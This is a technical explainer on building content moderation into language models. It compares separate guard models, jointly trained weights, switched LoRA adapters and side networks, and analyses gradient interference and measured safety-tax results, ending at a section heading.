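# Adding moderation to a language model without degrading its text: separate paths, shared computation and their costs

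## Generation, moderation and what it means for them to interfere

Content moderation for a language model means deciding whether a user's prompt or the model's reply falls under some definition of harm, such as incitement to violence or instructions for making a weapon. Many developers use a classifier separate from the language model. Others build moderation into the language model itself, so that generation and moderation share many of the same components. This saves memory and computation, but each task can then make the model worse at the other. Interference is a loss of performance on one task caused by training or running the other. For example, replies may get worse because the model also learned to classify, or a classifier may miss harmful prompts because it has to use features that the model learned for writing.

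The base model is the language model that writes the replies, before anyone adds moderation to it. The generation path is the computation that turns a prompt into reply text, and the moderation path is the one that turns a prompt or a reply into a harmfulness score. The two paths may share anywhere from none to nearly all of their computation.

### From a prompt to the next token

A tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in the order of the computation. The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. These vectors then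 pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, in which the vector at one position draws on the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the incoming vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

At the top of the stack, the hidden state at the question mark carries information about the whole question. The language-modelling head, a single matrix, turns this hidden state into one number (a logit) for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) writes this chain as $h_{\text{chat}}(f(\phi(x)))$, where $x$ is the tokenized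 text, $\phi$ the embedding, $f$ the stack of layers and $h_{\text{chat}}$ the head. A moderation path may reuse $\phi$ and $f$ and attach a different head, or alter $f$ as well.

The amount of computation moderation needs depends largely on attention. For each token, the attention block multiplies the hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far to get a set of weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so keys and values stay the same once computed, and the model stores them in the KV cache. According to *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025), this reduces the work at step $t$ from the order of $t^2 d$ operations to the order of $td$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors.

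Generation therefore has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and fills the cache; in decode, it produces one token per step and adds that token's keys and values. According to *TokenGate* (2026), prefill computation grows with the square of the prompt's length in the attention blocks and linearly in the feed-forward blocks, while the cache's memory grows linearly. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives the cache size per token as twice the product of the number of layers, the number of key-value heads and the dimension of each head. A model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 thus stores 65,536 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a 4,000-token conversation takes up about half a gigabyte. The cache also works only with the weights that produced it, so a moderation path with different attention weights generally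 has to process the conversation again from the start.

### Scoring harm

A moderation path usually outputs a moderation score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, is 90%. The false positive rate, the share of safe items that it flags, is 1%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 90 out of 189, or about 48%, so more than half of the flags fall on harmless prompts despite the low false positive rate.

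Moving the threshold changes all three numbers, so researchers also report summaries over every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random safe one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items in the test set, so AUPRC values from test sets with different shares are not directly comparable.

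Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead readers about reliability when negatives greatly outnumber positives, as they do in moderation of ordinary traffic. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is more sensitive to this imbalance, but only if the test set has a realistic share of harmful items. Neither the AUPRC nor the area under the ROC curve determines how many safe requests a deployed system will block, since that depends on the threshold.

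### Why developers reuse the base model's computation

A guard model is a separate model that only classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. It has its own weights, so training it cannot alter the base model. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* that developers can also update the guard quickly when a new vulnerability appears, and can keep different policies for different applications of one base model.

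A separate guard model requires a second set of weights in memory and a second pass over the same text. For a guard as large as the base model, Krishna and colleagues count 100% more arithmetic operations. Elesedy and colleagues at Samsung consider the extra memory prohibitive on devices such as phones. They also consider it wasteful, because the guard model needs much the same language understanding as the chat model.

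A smaller guard adds less delay. The model in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses only a few billion parameters at a time and outputs a single token, so nearly all of its delay comes from prefill. On one accelerator, with contexts of at most 4,096 tokens, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network overhead.

Moderation can add computation without adding delay. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores each token of a reply while the base model generates the next one. Scoring a token takes about 23 milliseconds, whether 128 or 1,024 tokens precede it, and the user waits longer only if the base model generates a token in less time than that. The operator pays for the extra computation in either case.

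Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that an earlier Anthropic system of separate classifiers added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. Anthropic's newer system first applies a linear probe, a weighted sum of the base model's own internal activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% and used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single separate classifier that monitors the whole exchange. Only part of this reduction came from the probe. Two-stage screening, newer models and a better pipeline had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4, and the version with probes cut it by a further factor of about eight.

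*PGuard* (2026), by engineers at Alibaba, runs the entire moderation path alongside the base model's own pass. The measured end-to-end overhead was 0.82% to 2.26% on a base model with more than 100 billion parameters. The overhead is small because the classifier receives hidden states that already encode a good deal about the text's meaning.

Reuse also has drawbacks. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a standalone guard, lists three: a classifier on hidden states works with only one particular base model, cannot screen a prompt before that model has processed it, and cannot be used with a closed model behind a commercial interface. The paper is arguing for a competing approach, but these limits follow from how such a classifier is built and are hard to dispute.

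### The LoRA update

Other designs reuse the base model's weights and add an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters, while the original weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed as a cheap way to fit one large model to many tasks. Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

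$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB,$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. (Hu and colleagues write the product as $BA$, with the names of the two matrices exchanged.)

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. $B$ compresses the layer's $n$ input numbers to $r$ numbers, and $A$ expands those to the $m$ output numbers, so the adapter can change the output along at most $r$ independent directions. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune the training settings when $r$ changes. If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million entries, whereas $A$ and $B$ at rank 32 have 262,144 in total, or 1.6% as many.

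One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so before training the adapted layer behaves exactly like the original. After training, a developer can either add the matrices' product permanently to $W$, which leaves a single model with no additional delay, or keep it separate and switch it on and off. Dual-path moderation needs the second option because, with the adapter off, the layer multiplies by $W$ alone, as it did before moderation training.

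### Four costs

Moderation may change the generated text. The best-known example is the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that follows safety training of the base model's own weights. Training one set of weights to both classify and write carries a similar risk, because every update for one task also changes the parameters the other depends on.

A shared moderation path may also be less accurate than a dedicated guard model. *Side-Tuning* (Zhang, Sax and colleagues, 2019), a study of how to add tasks to a frozen network, points out that a classifier on top of the network's features cannot recover information the network has discarded. A base model that learned to predict text may have discarded information that a particular harm policy requires.

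Moderation also adds compute and delay, and it blocks some safe requests. These blocked requests should be counted separately from accuracy, because a classifier with a high AUC can still stop many harmless users if the operator sets a low threshold. At a million requests a day, the two rates that Cunningham and colleagues report would come to 3,800 and 500 blocked requests, most of them probably harmless if harmful traffic is rare.

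Leaving the weights unchanged prevents only the first of these costs, changed text, and only while the moderation result does not alter the text. Elesedy and colleagues write that switching off their adapters recovers exactly the original chat model, "so no loss in chat performance is possible". This is true of the generation path alone. But most operators want to act on the moderation result, so they add a gate, a rule that uses the moderation score to decide whether to change or block the generated text. A false positive at the gate replaces a good reply with a refusal, which makes the assistant worse for the user even though the base model's weights are unchanged.

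In *PGuard*, the moderation path leaves the token logits and the sampling procedure unchanged, but the application can use the scores to report a reply, interrupt it or steer it. When the application reports a reply, the reader still receives what the base model would have written, whereas interrupting because of a mistaken score cuts off a harmless reply.

### What the designs share and what they change

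The designs differ in how much of the base model the moderation path uses and in whether anything flows back from moderation into generation.

| Design | Shared with the generation path | What moderation adds or changes | Generated text before any gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | Nothing | A second model and a second pass | Unchanged |
| Shared weights | All or most weights | Training updates the base model itself | May change on any prompt |
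| Switched adapters | The frozen weights | Small matrices, active only during moderation | Unchanged while the adapter is off |
| Read-only heads | Frozen weights and hidden states | A classifier on the hidden states | Unchanged |
| Side networks | Frozen weights and hidden states at many layers | A small network beside the base model | Unchanged |
| Steering paths | Frozen weights and usually hidden states | A signal that alters the logits or hidden states | Changes by design |

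Switched adapters such as LoRA-Guard save memory by sharing weights with the language model, but they tend to need a separate pass because an active adapter changes the hidden states. Read-only heads and side networks use the hidden states from the generation pass, so they save computation as well, but they cannot adjust those states to suit moderation. Krishna and colleagues test both designs and also build a variant that steers the text to make replies safer, which gives up the guarantee of unchanged output.

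### Side-tuning and ladder side-tuning

The idea of adding a small network beside an unchanged one predates its use in moderation. Zhang and colleagues distinguished substitutive methods, which overwrite a network's parameters for each new task, from additive methods, which freeze the parameters and add new ones. Their additive method, side-tuning, combines the output of a frozen base network $B$ with that of a small trainable network $S$, for example as $\alpha B(x) + (1-\alpha)S(x)$, where $\alpha$ is a blending weight unrelated to the constant in LoRA. Each new task gets its own side network, so learning it cannot damage the earlier ones. In a sequence of twelve image tasks, errors on tasks already learned stayed flat under side-tuning but rose sharply under the substitutive methods.

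Side-tuning joins the two networks only at the end. Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) found in *LST* that this late combination hurt performance in language transformers. Their ladder side-tuning connects the side network to the base network's intermediate activations at many layers, and each connection first projects the activations down to a smaller size. They wanted to save memory during training. Because the base network never depends on the side network, training does not have to propagate gradients back through the base network, and memory use fell by 69% compared with full fine-tuning, against 26% for other methods with a similar number of trainable parameters. Krishna and colleagues later used this architecture for safety classification, where the one-way connection is useful because the side network can draw on every layer of the base model without changing its reply.

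## Training one set of weights for both tasks

The most direct way to make one model both generate and moderate text is to train all of its weights on both tasks. A developer adds examples labelled safe or unsafe to the usual training text, updates the network on the mixture and deploys a single set of weights, so there is no second model to store or adapter to switch. How much the tasks interfere depends on how their training updates combine.

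### The joint loss

Write $\theta$ for the shared weights. The generation loss $L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$ is high when the model gives little probability to the correct next token in its training text. The moderation loss $L_{\text{mod}}(\theta)$ is high when its harmfulness scores are far from the labels. Joint training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{mod}}(\theta),$$

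where $\beta$ sets how much moderation counts.

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to every weight. Let $g_{\text{gen}}$ and $g_{\text{mod}}$ be the gradients of the two losses. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta(g_{\text{gen}} + \beta g_{\text{mod}})$. Over a short enough step a loss is almost linear, so the generation loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with the displacement:

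$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}} \approx -\eta \lVert g_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2 - \eta\beta \langle g_{\text{gen}}, g_{\text{mod}} \rangle.$$

The first term is the improvement from training on text. The second is the effect of moderation training on the text. Moderation training helps generation if the inner product is positive and hurts it if the inner product is negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients $g_{\text{gen}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{mod}} = (-0.5, 1)$, and $\beta = 1$. The inner product of the gradients is $-0.5$, so the moderation part of the step raises the generation loss by $0.5\eta$. The generation part lowers it by $\eta$, so the joint step lowers it by $0.5\eta$, half as much as the generation part would alone. With $\beta = 3$, the moderation part adds $1.5\eta$, and the joint step raises the generation loss by $0.5\eta$. Training on moderation data alone also raises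 it by $0.5\eta$.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They compare a joint step on safety and reasoning data with a step on reasoning data alone. The difference in reasoning performance is minus $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients, plus terms of order $\eta^2$.

### Projecting the conflict away

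If the trouble comes from one component of the gradient, a developer can remove that component before taking the step. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method of this kind, PCGrad, for networks that learn several tasks at once. They call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. In that case PCGrad replaces the moderation gradient with

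$$g_{\text{mod}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{mod}}, g_{\text{gen}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{gen}},$$

and changes the generation gradient in the same way, with the roles exchanged. It leaves gradients that do not conflict as they are, so the tasks can still help each other.

In the example, projection changes $g_{\text{mod}}$ to $(0, 1)$ and $g_{\text{gen}}$ to $(0.8, 0.4)$. Updating with their sum lowers the generation loss by $0.8\eta$ and the moderation loss by $\eta$, compared with $0.5\eta$ and $0.75\eta$ without projection. Part of the gain comes from a longer step, since the sum of the projected gradients is 44% longer than the original sum.

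Sun and colleagues project only the safety gradient, because they want to protect reasoning and accept less progress on safety. Their formula gives the closest vector to the original safety gradient that does not conflict with the reasoning gradient. In the example, the resulting step direction is $(1, 1)$. The generation loss then falls by $\eta$, just as it would without moderation training, while the moderation loss falls by $0.5\eta$ instead of $0.75\eta$, a third less.

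These figures assume very short steps. If the generation loss curves upward along the second weight, with second derivative $h$, a projected moderation step of $-\eta(0,1)$ has no first-order effect on the generation loss but still raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\eta^2$. With $h = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, that is 0.005, equal to the first-order increase that the projection removed.

Sun and colleagues bound the total of such losses. If $K$ is the largest curvature of the reasoning objective along the training path, the drop in reasoning performance after $T$ steps is at most

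$$\frac{K}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t^2 \lVert d_t \rVert^2,$$

where $d_t$ is the combined direction of step $t$. Small steps keep the bound low, but every further step adds to it. The projection therefore limits the damage without ruling it out, and the paper's claim that it effectively eliminates the tax on reasoning is correct only to first order.

Yu and colleagues prove theorems about the sum of the two losses under PCGrad, which do not guarantee that each task keeps its performance. For convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the sum or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. At such a point, such as one with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, both projected gradients are zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because training estimates each gradient from a small random batch, and the noise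 keeps the gradients from being exactly opposite.

Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which one PCGrad step reaches a lower combined loss than an ordinary step. The gradients must conflict strongly, the curvature must be high and the step must be large enough for that curvature to matter. For gradients of lengths $a$ and $b$, the cosine of the angle between them must be at or below $-2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. In the two-weight example this threshold is about $-0.99$ and the cosine is $-0.45$, so the theorem does not apply. Gradients of very different lengths meet the cosine condition more easily, and in those cases one task would otherwise dominate the update.

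Projection also depends on the data used to compute $g_{\text{gen}}$. If those data include mathematics and code but no translation, projection removes conflicts with mathematics and code, but translation can still get worse.

### Freezing the shared weights

Dual-path designs avoid the calculation by freezing $\theta$ and giving moderation its own parameters $\psi$, such as an adapter or a classifier head. The losses become $L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$ and $L_{\text{mod}}(\theta, \psi)$, and moderation training changes only $\psi$. Since $\psi$ does not appear in the generation loss, the interference term and the higher-order terms are all zero, whatever the step size, curvature, number of steps or training data. This is why Elesedy and colleagues recover the original chat model when they switch their adapters off.

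The disadvantage is to moderation, because training can lower $L_{\text{mod}}$ only by choosing $\psi$, with $\theta$ fixed at values that suited generation. On the training data, the lowest $L_{\text{mod}}$ achievable this way can equal the lowest achievable by training $\theta$ and $\psi$ together for moderation, but it cannot be lower.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers often add safety behaviour after general training, using only safety data, so the objective no longer includes the generation loss. Training a network on a new task without the old data can cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier skills.

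The damage to generation starts small and builds up as the weights move. A well-trained base model sits near a minimum of its generation loss, where the gradient $g_{\text{gen}}$ is close to zero, so the first moderation steps barely raise that loss. In a simple quadratic approximation with curvature $h$, moving the weights a distance $d$ from the minimum raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$, so moving ten times as far raises it a hundred times as much. In joint training, $g_{\text{gen}}$ grows with the distance and pulls the weights back towards the minimum. Training on safety data alone does not compute $g_{\text{gen}}$, so the weights keep moving as long as the safety loss falls.

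Unrelated tasks may interfere with each other even in a large model, where their gradients are almost always close to perpendicular because the space has billions of dimensions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines how harmless fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems, weakens a model's safety training. According to its analysis, the first updates may be perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss gradually turns the training path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the movement along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The mathematics should also apply to the reverse case, in which moderation training damages generation, although the paper does not test it. The analysis also reveals a weakness in any method that identifies the sensitive directions once, before training, and avoids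 only those.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the alignment tax to interference that resembles catastrophic forgetting. It also lists other possible causes, including poor selection of training data, a badly specified objective, refusals calibrated too strictly, optimiser settings and benchmarks sensitive to small changes. Freezing the base model's weights prevents the part of the tax that comes from changing them, whatever the cause.

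### Chat models that flag their own text

Some researchers have trained a chat model to moderate its own output with the same weights that write it. Self-Guard (Wang et al., 2023) first trains the model to recognise harmful content, then to end every reply with a tag marking it as harmful or harmless. A simple filter can then withhold replies tagged as harmful. Wang and colleagues reported no decline in the model's general ability after this training.

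The model writes the tag after the reply, so the tag cannot influence any word of the reply. Any interference with the reply comes from the changes that training made to the weights.

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) instead add a new token to the vocabulary and fine-tune the model to produce it whenever harmful content appears or is about to appear. The model therefore classifies its text continuously as it writes. They argue that training a model to refuse inherently damages its abilities, because it drastically changes the output distribution on harmful requests, from an unsafe answer to a refusal. Teaching the model to insert one extra token changes the distribution much less and, they argue, preserves its usefulness.

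The softmax function gives a reason to expect that adding a flag token will have only a small effect on ordinary text. If the flag gets probability $p$ and all other logits stay the same, the probability of every ordinary token is multiplied by $1-p$, so the ratios between them do not change. On harmless text, $p$ should be tiny and the effect negligible. But fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so the other logits may change too. Once the model has produced the flag, the flag also becomes part of the context for all later tokens, unless the system removes it. Only tests before and after fine-tuning can show how small the effect is.

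### Measured losses from safety training

Many more measurements exist for training a model to refuse harmful requests or to write replies that people prefer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) became the standard early example. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce replies that human raters would score highly. Its scores on several public language benchmarks fell, and OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text during this training.

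A later, broader study of RLHF by Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

The losses can be much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. Other researchers had made this model by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of reasoning. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and postgraduate-level science questions (GPQA), and used a moderation model to count harmful answers to 1,000 test questions.

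| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.80% |

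DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by about half, to below the level of the model before any reasoning training. The safety training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its scores are noisy, but the fall on MATH500 from 91.60% to 48.80% is far too large to be noise. DirectRefusal's safety result may be better than it would be on other test questions, because its training and test questions both come from the BeaverTails collection. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points.

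Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model also lost accuracy. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 55.56% to 40.40% with DirectRefusal but only to 54.55% with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did little damage because a closely related DeepSeek model had written its examples, so the text resembled what the model would have produced itself. SafeChain also improved safety only a little, reducing harmful answers from 50.70% to 42.10%. With SafeChain, another model, LIMO32B, fell from 49.49% to 41.41% in accuracy, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.50% to 30.50%.

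The length of the reasoning in the examples does not alone explain the pattern. The dataset with short reasoning did more damage in these tests, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. DirectRefusal's fixed wording may matter more than its length, since training on it rewards the model for repeating the same few sentences instead of reasoning through the question.

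Sun and colleagues report newer results for several safety methods on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.50 across five tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. Five earlier or generic methods lowered this average to between 59.95 and 63.49. The researchers' own method, which combines reinforcement learning, general reasoning data and gradient projection, lowered it only to 64.82 and raised the average on their safety tests from 44.03 to 92.80.

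The 7-billion-parameter model's small average loss includes a larger one on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where its score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, in which case the model would have solved ten fewer, and chance could account for part of that drop. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose slightly, from 73.35 to 73.84, and its LiveCodeBench score improved, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 3.1 points. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU. The losses are modest and affect different skills in different models, so an average over a few benchmarks can easily obscure them.

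Safety fine-tuning often reduces a model's general performance, but the loss ranges from none on average to half of the model's accuracy, depending on the data and the training method. These results are also evidence against the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which says that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance".

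Most of the measured degradation comes from training on refusals or preferred replies, not from adding a classifier. Refusal examples directly train the model to produce particular text, and a model that has learned to cut its reasoning short on harmful questions may do the same on difficult mathematics. A classification loss does not specify what text to produce, so it may do less damage. But it also does nothing to preserve the model's text, and it can change the shared weights just as much if the developer weights it heavily or trains for long enough. The refusal results show that brief training on a thousand examples can badly damage a large model, but not how much damage to expect from moderation training.

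### What the remedies recover

The oldest remedy is to replay general data during safety training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Replay puts $L_{\text{gen}}$ back into the objective, so the gradient of $L_{\text{gen}}$ again pulls the weights towards values that produce good text. The developer must pay for the additional training and needs data that cover the abilities worth keeping.

Sun and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, which allows a rough estimate of what replay and projection each contribute. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.13% without general reasoning data, 32.53% with the data but without projection, and 33.73% with both. The original model scored 39.76%. On MATH-500 the scores were 90.60%, 90.60% and 93.06%, in the same order, against the original model's 92.80%, so the full method recovered all of the lost math performance.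 Removing the reasoning data presumably disabled projection as well, because projection needs a reasoning gradient. If so, replay and projection together recovered 3.6 of the 9.6 points lost on code, and replay accounted for two thirds of that recovery.

When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict strongly, projection removes much of the safety gradient, which slows safety training. Sun and colleagues therefore keep only the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety update but could leave some skills unprotected, because safety training is most likely to harm performance on the examples they drop.

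*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a broader projection, called OGPSA. It computes gradients on a small representative sample of general data and finds a few directions that capture most of their variation. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the method replaces each safety gradient $g$ with

$$g - UU^{\top}g,$$

which has no component along any of them. PCGrad would leave a gradient of $(0.5, 1)$ unchanged next to $g_{\text{gen}} = (1, 0)$, because the two agree. OGPSA would reduce it to $(0, 1)$ if $U$ contained the first direction, and so give up an update that helped both tasks. In return it protects several general skills at once. The paper reports a better trade-off between safety and general ability than standard training across several models and stages of alignment.

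After safety training, a developer can merge models by combining the weights from before and after that training, for example by averaging them. According to the survey, Lin and colleagues found merging the most effective of the remedies they tested for the loss caused by RLHF, though some loss remained. Merging may work because, in the quadratic model, moving the weights halfway back to the original reduces $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$ to a quarter of its value, while a safety gain proportional to the distance falls only by half. This does not help a developer who needs the full safety gain.

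Developers can also restrict which weights safety training may change. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* mentions RPSA, a method that freezes the parameters most critical for reasoning and trains the rest. This is a partial version of the dual-path approach, but it doesn't guarantee unchanged text because the trained weights still take part in generation.

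The same is true of low-rank updates that a developer merges into the base model. They can do harm despite their low rank. In the two-weight example, an update confined to the direction $(-0.5, 1)$ still causes the full loss of $0.5\eta$.

A developer can instead keep different updates apart during training. *LS-Guard* (Liang and Liao, 2026) does this inside a separate guard model that protects several chat models. Prompts that one chat model refuses can succeed against another, so the guard has one central LoRA adapter, trained on all the chat models' replies, and an additional adapter for each chat model. When the guard checks a conversation, it runs the central adapter together with the adapter for that conversation's chat model.

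Adapters trained separately on such similar data tend to learn much the same thing. Liang and Liao therefore add a penalty to the training loss. If $\Delta W_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes to a weight matrix, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i<j} \lVert \Delta W_i^{\top} \Delta W_j \rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$, squared, stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. When the penalty is zero, any output that one adapter adds to the layer is perpendicular to any output that another adds. A further penalty keeps the central adapter close to its starting point, so that no single chat model's data can pull it away from what the others have in common.

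When protecting GPT-3.5, the guard reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.890, compared with 0.870 for the best competing guard. Its score fell to 0.86 without the central adapter and to 0.87 without the specific adapters. For the chat model Mistral, LoRA-Guard was marginally ahead, at 0.877 against 0.876. As Liang and Liao increased the weight of the orthogonality penalty from zero, accuracy first rose because the adapters interfered less with each other, then fell because too much separation kept them from sharing what they had in common.

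Liang and Liao apply the penalty only between moderation adapters. Their chat model has separate weights, so training the adapters could not change its text. A similar penalty on shared weights would protect the text less than freezing would. Training can leave a small overlap if that improves classification, and even if one layer's outputs are perpendicular, later layers can mix them again before the model produces its next token.

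## Low-rank adapters switched on only for moderation

In LoRA-Guard, Elesedy and colleagues use one set of frozen weights for both a chat model and its guard. They switch LoRA adapters on to classify text and off to generate it, so adding the guard doesn't change the chat model's replies. The main doubts are how accurate a guard with so few added parameters can be and how well it handles text unlike its training data.

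### One model, two paths

The chat model computes its next-token logits as $h_{\text{chat}}(f(\phi(x)))$, where $\phi$ is the embedding, $f$ is the stack of layers and $h_{\text{chat}}$ is the language-modelling head. The guard uses the same tokenizer and embedding but computes $h_{\text{guard}}(f'(\phi(x)))$, where $f'$ is $f$ with the adapters on and $h_{\text{guard}}$ is a linear layer that replaces the language-modelling head. This layer outputs one logit for safe or unsafe and one for each category of harm. The text $x$ can be the user's prompt, the model's reply or both together.

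Let $u$ be the vector that enters an adapted weight matrix $W$. The output is

$$Wu + s\,\frac{\alpha}{r}ABu,$$

where the switch $s$ is 1 during moderation and 0 during generation. Training adjusts $A$, $B$ and the guard head but never $W$, so with $s = 0$ the stack computes $f$ and the original head produces the original logits. It makes no difference what the adapters have learned. They could classify at random, or turn the chat into gibberish if someone left them on, and the replies with the adapters off would still be the original ones.

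The claim that chat performance cannot suffer is therefore inferred from the design, and Elesedy and colleagues report no chat benchmark. The algebra is correct for an ideal implementation, but only a test would reveal a serving system that leaves the adapters on during chat.

They also suggest that adapters could replace safety fine-tuning of the chat model and avoid the losses it causes. Their experiments do not test this. The chat models in the second version of their paper are instruction-tuned Llama models, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so any losses from that training remain when the adapters are off.

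Merging the adapters into the weights would end the separation between the two paths. Both would run on $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$, so the chat head would receive hidden states adjusted for classification, and the moderation loss does not keep those states suitable for writing. To recover $W$, the system would have to subtract the update, which can leave rounding errors, or store a second copy of every adapted matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits per number, the copy would take up 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 27 megabytes for the adapters.

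The unmerged adapters add very little arithmetic of their own. The second pass that moderation needs costs far more.

### Counting the parameters

An adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $r(m+n)$ entries. LoRA-Guard uses rank 32 and adapts two matrices in each attention block. The paper calls them the "query and key values", which could mean the query and key projections or the query and value projections.

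For Llama-3.1-8B the count is the same either way. The query projection takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096. The key and value projections each put out only 1,024, because several query heads share one key-value head. The adapters in one layer therefore have

$$32\,(4096 + 4096) + 32\,(4096 + 1024) = 262{,}144 + 163{,}840 = 425{,}984$$

entries. The model has 32 layers, which gives 13,631,488, or about 0.17% of its eight billion parameters. The guard head adds only about 60,000. The same sum gives 9.2 million for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 3.4 million for the 1-billion-parameter one, in line with the rounded sizes that Elesedy and colleagues report.

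The adapters reportedly use 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than a separate guard model, depending on which guard model the operator would otherwise use. The adapters for the 8-billion-parameter chat model are about 600 times smaller than Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta. An operator could also protect the same chat model with Llama Guard 3 1B, and the adapters are closer to 100 times smaller than that.

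### The training recipe

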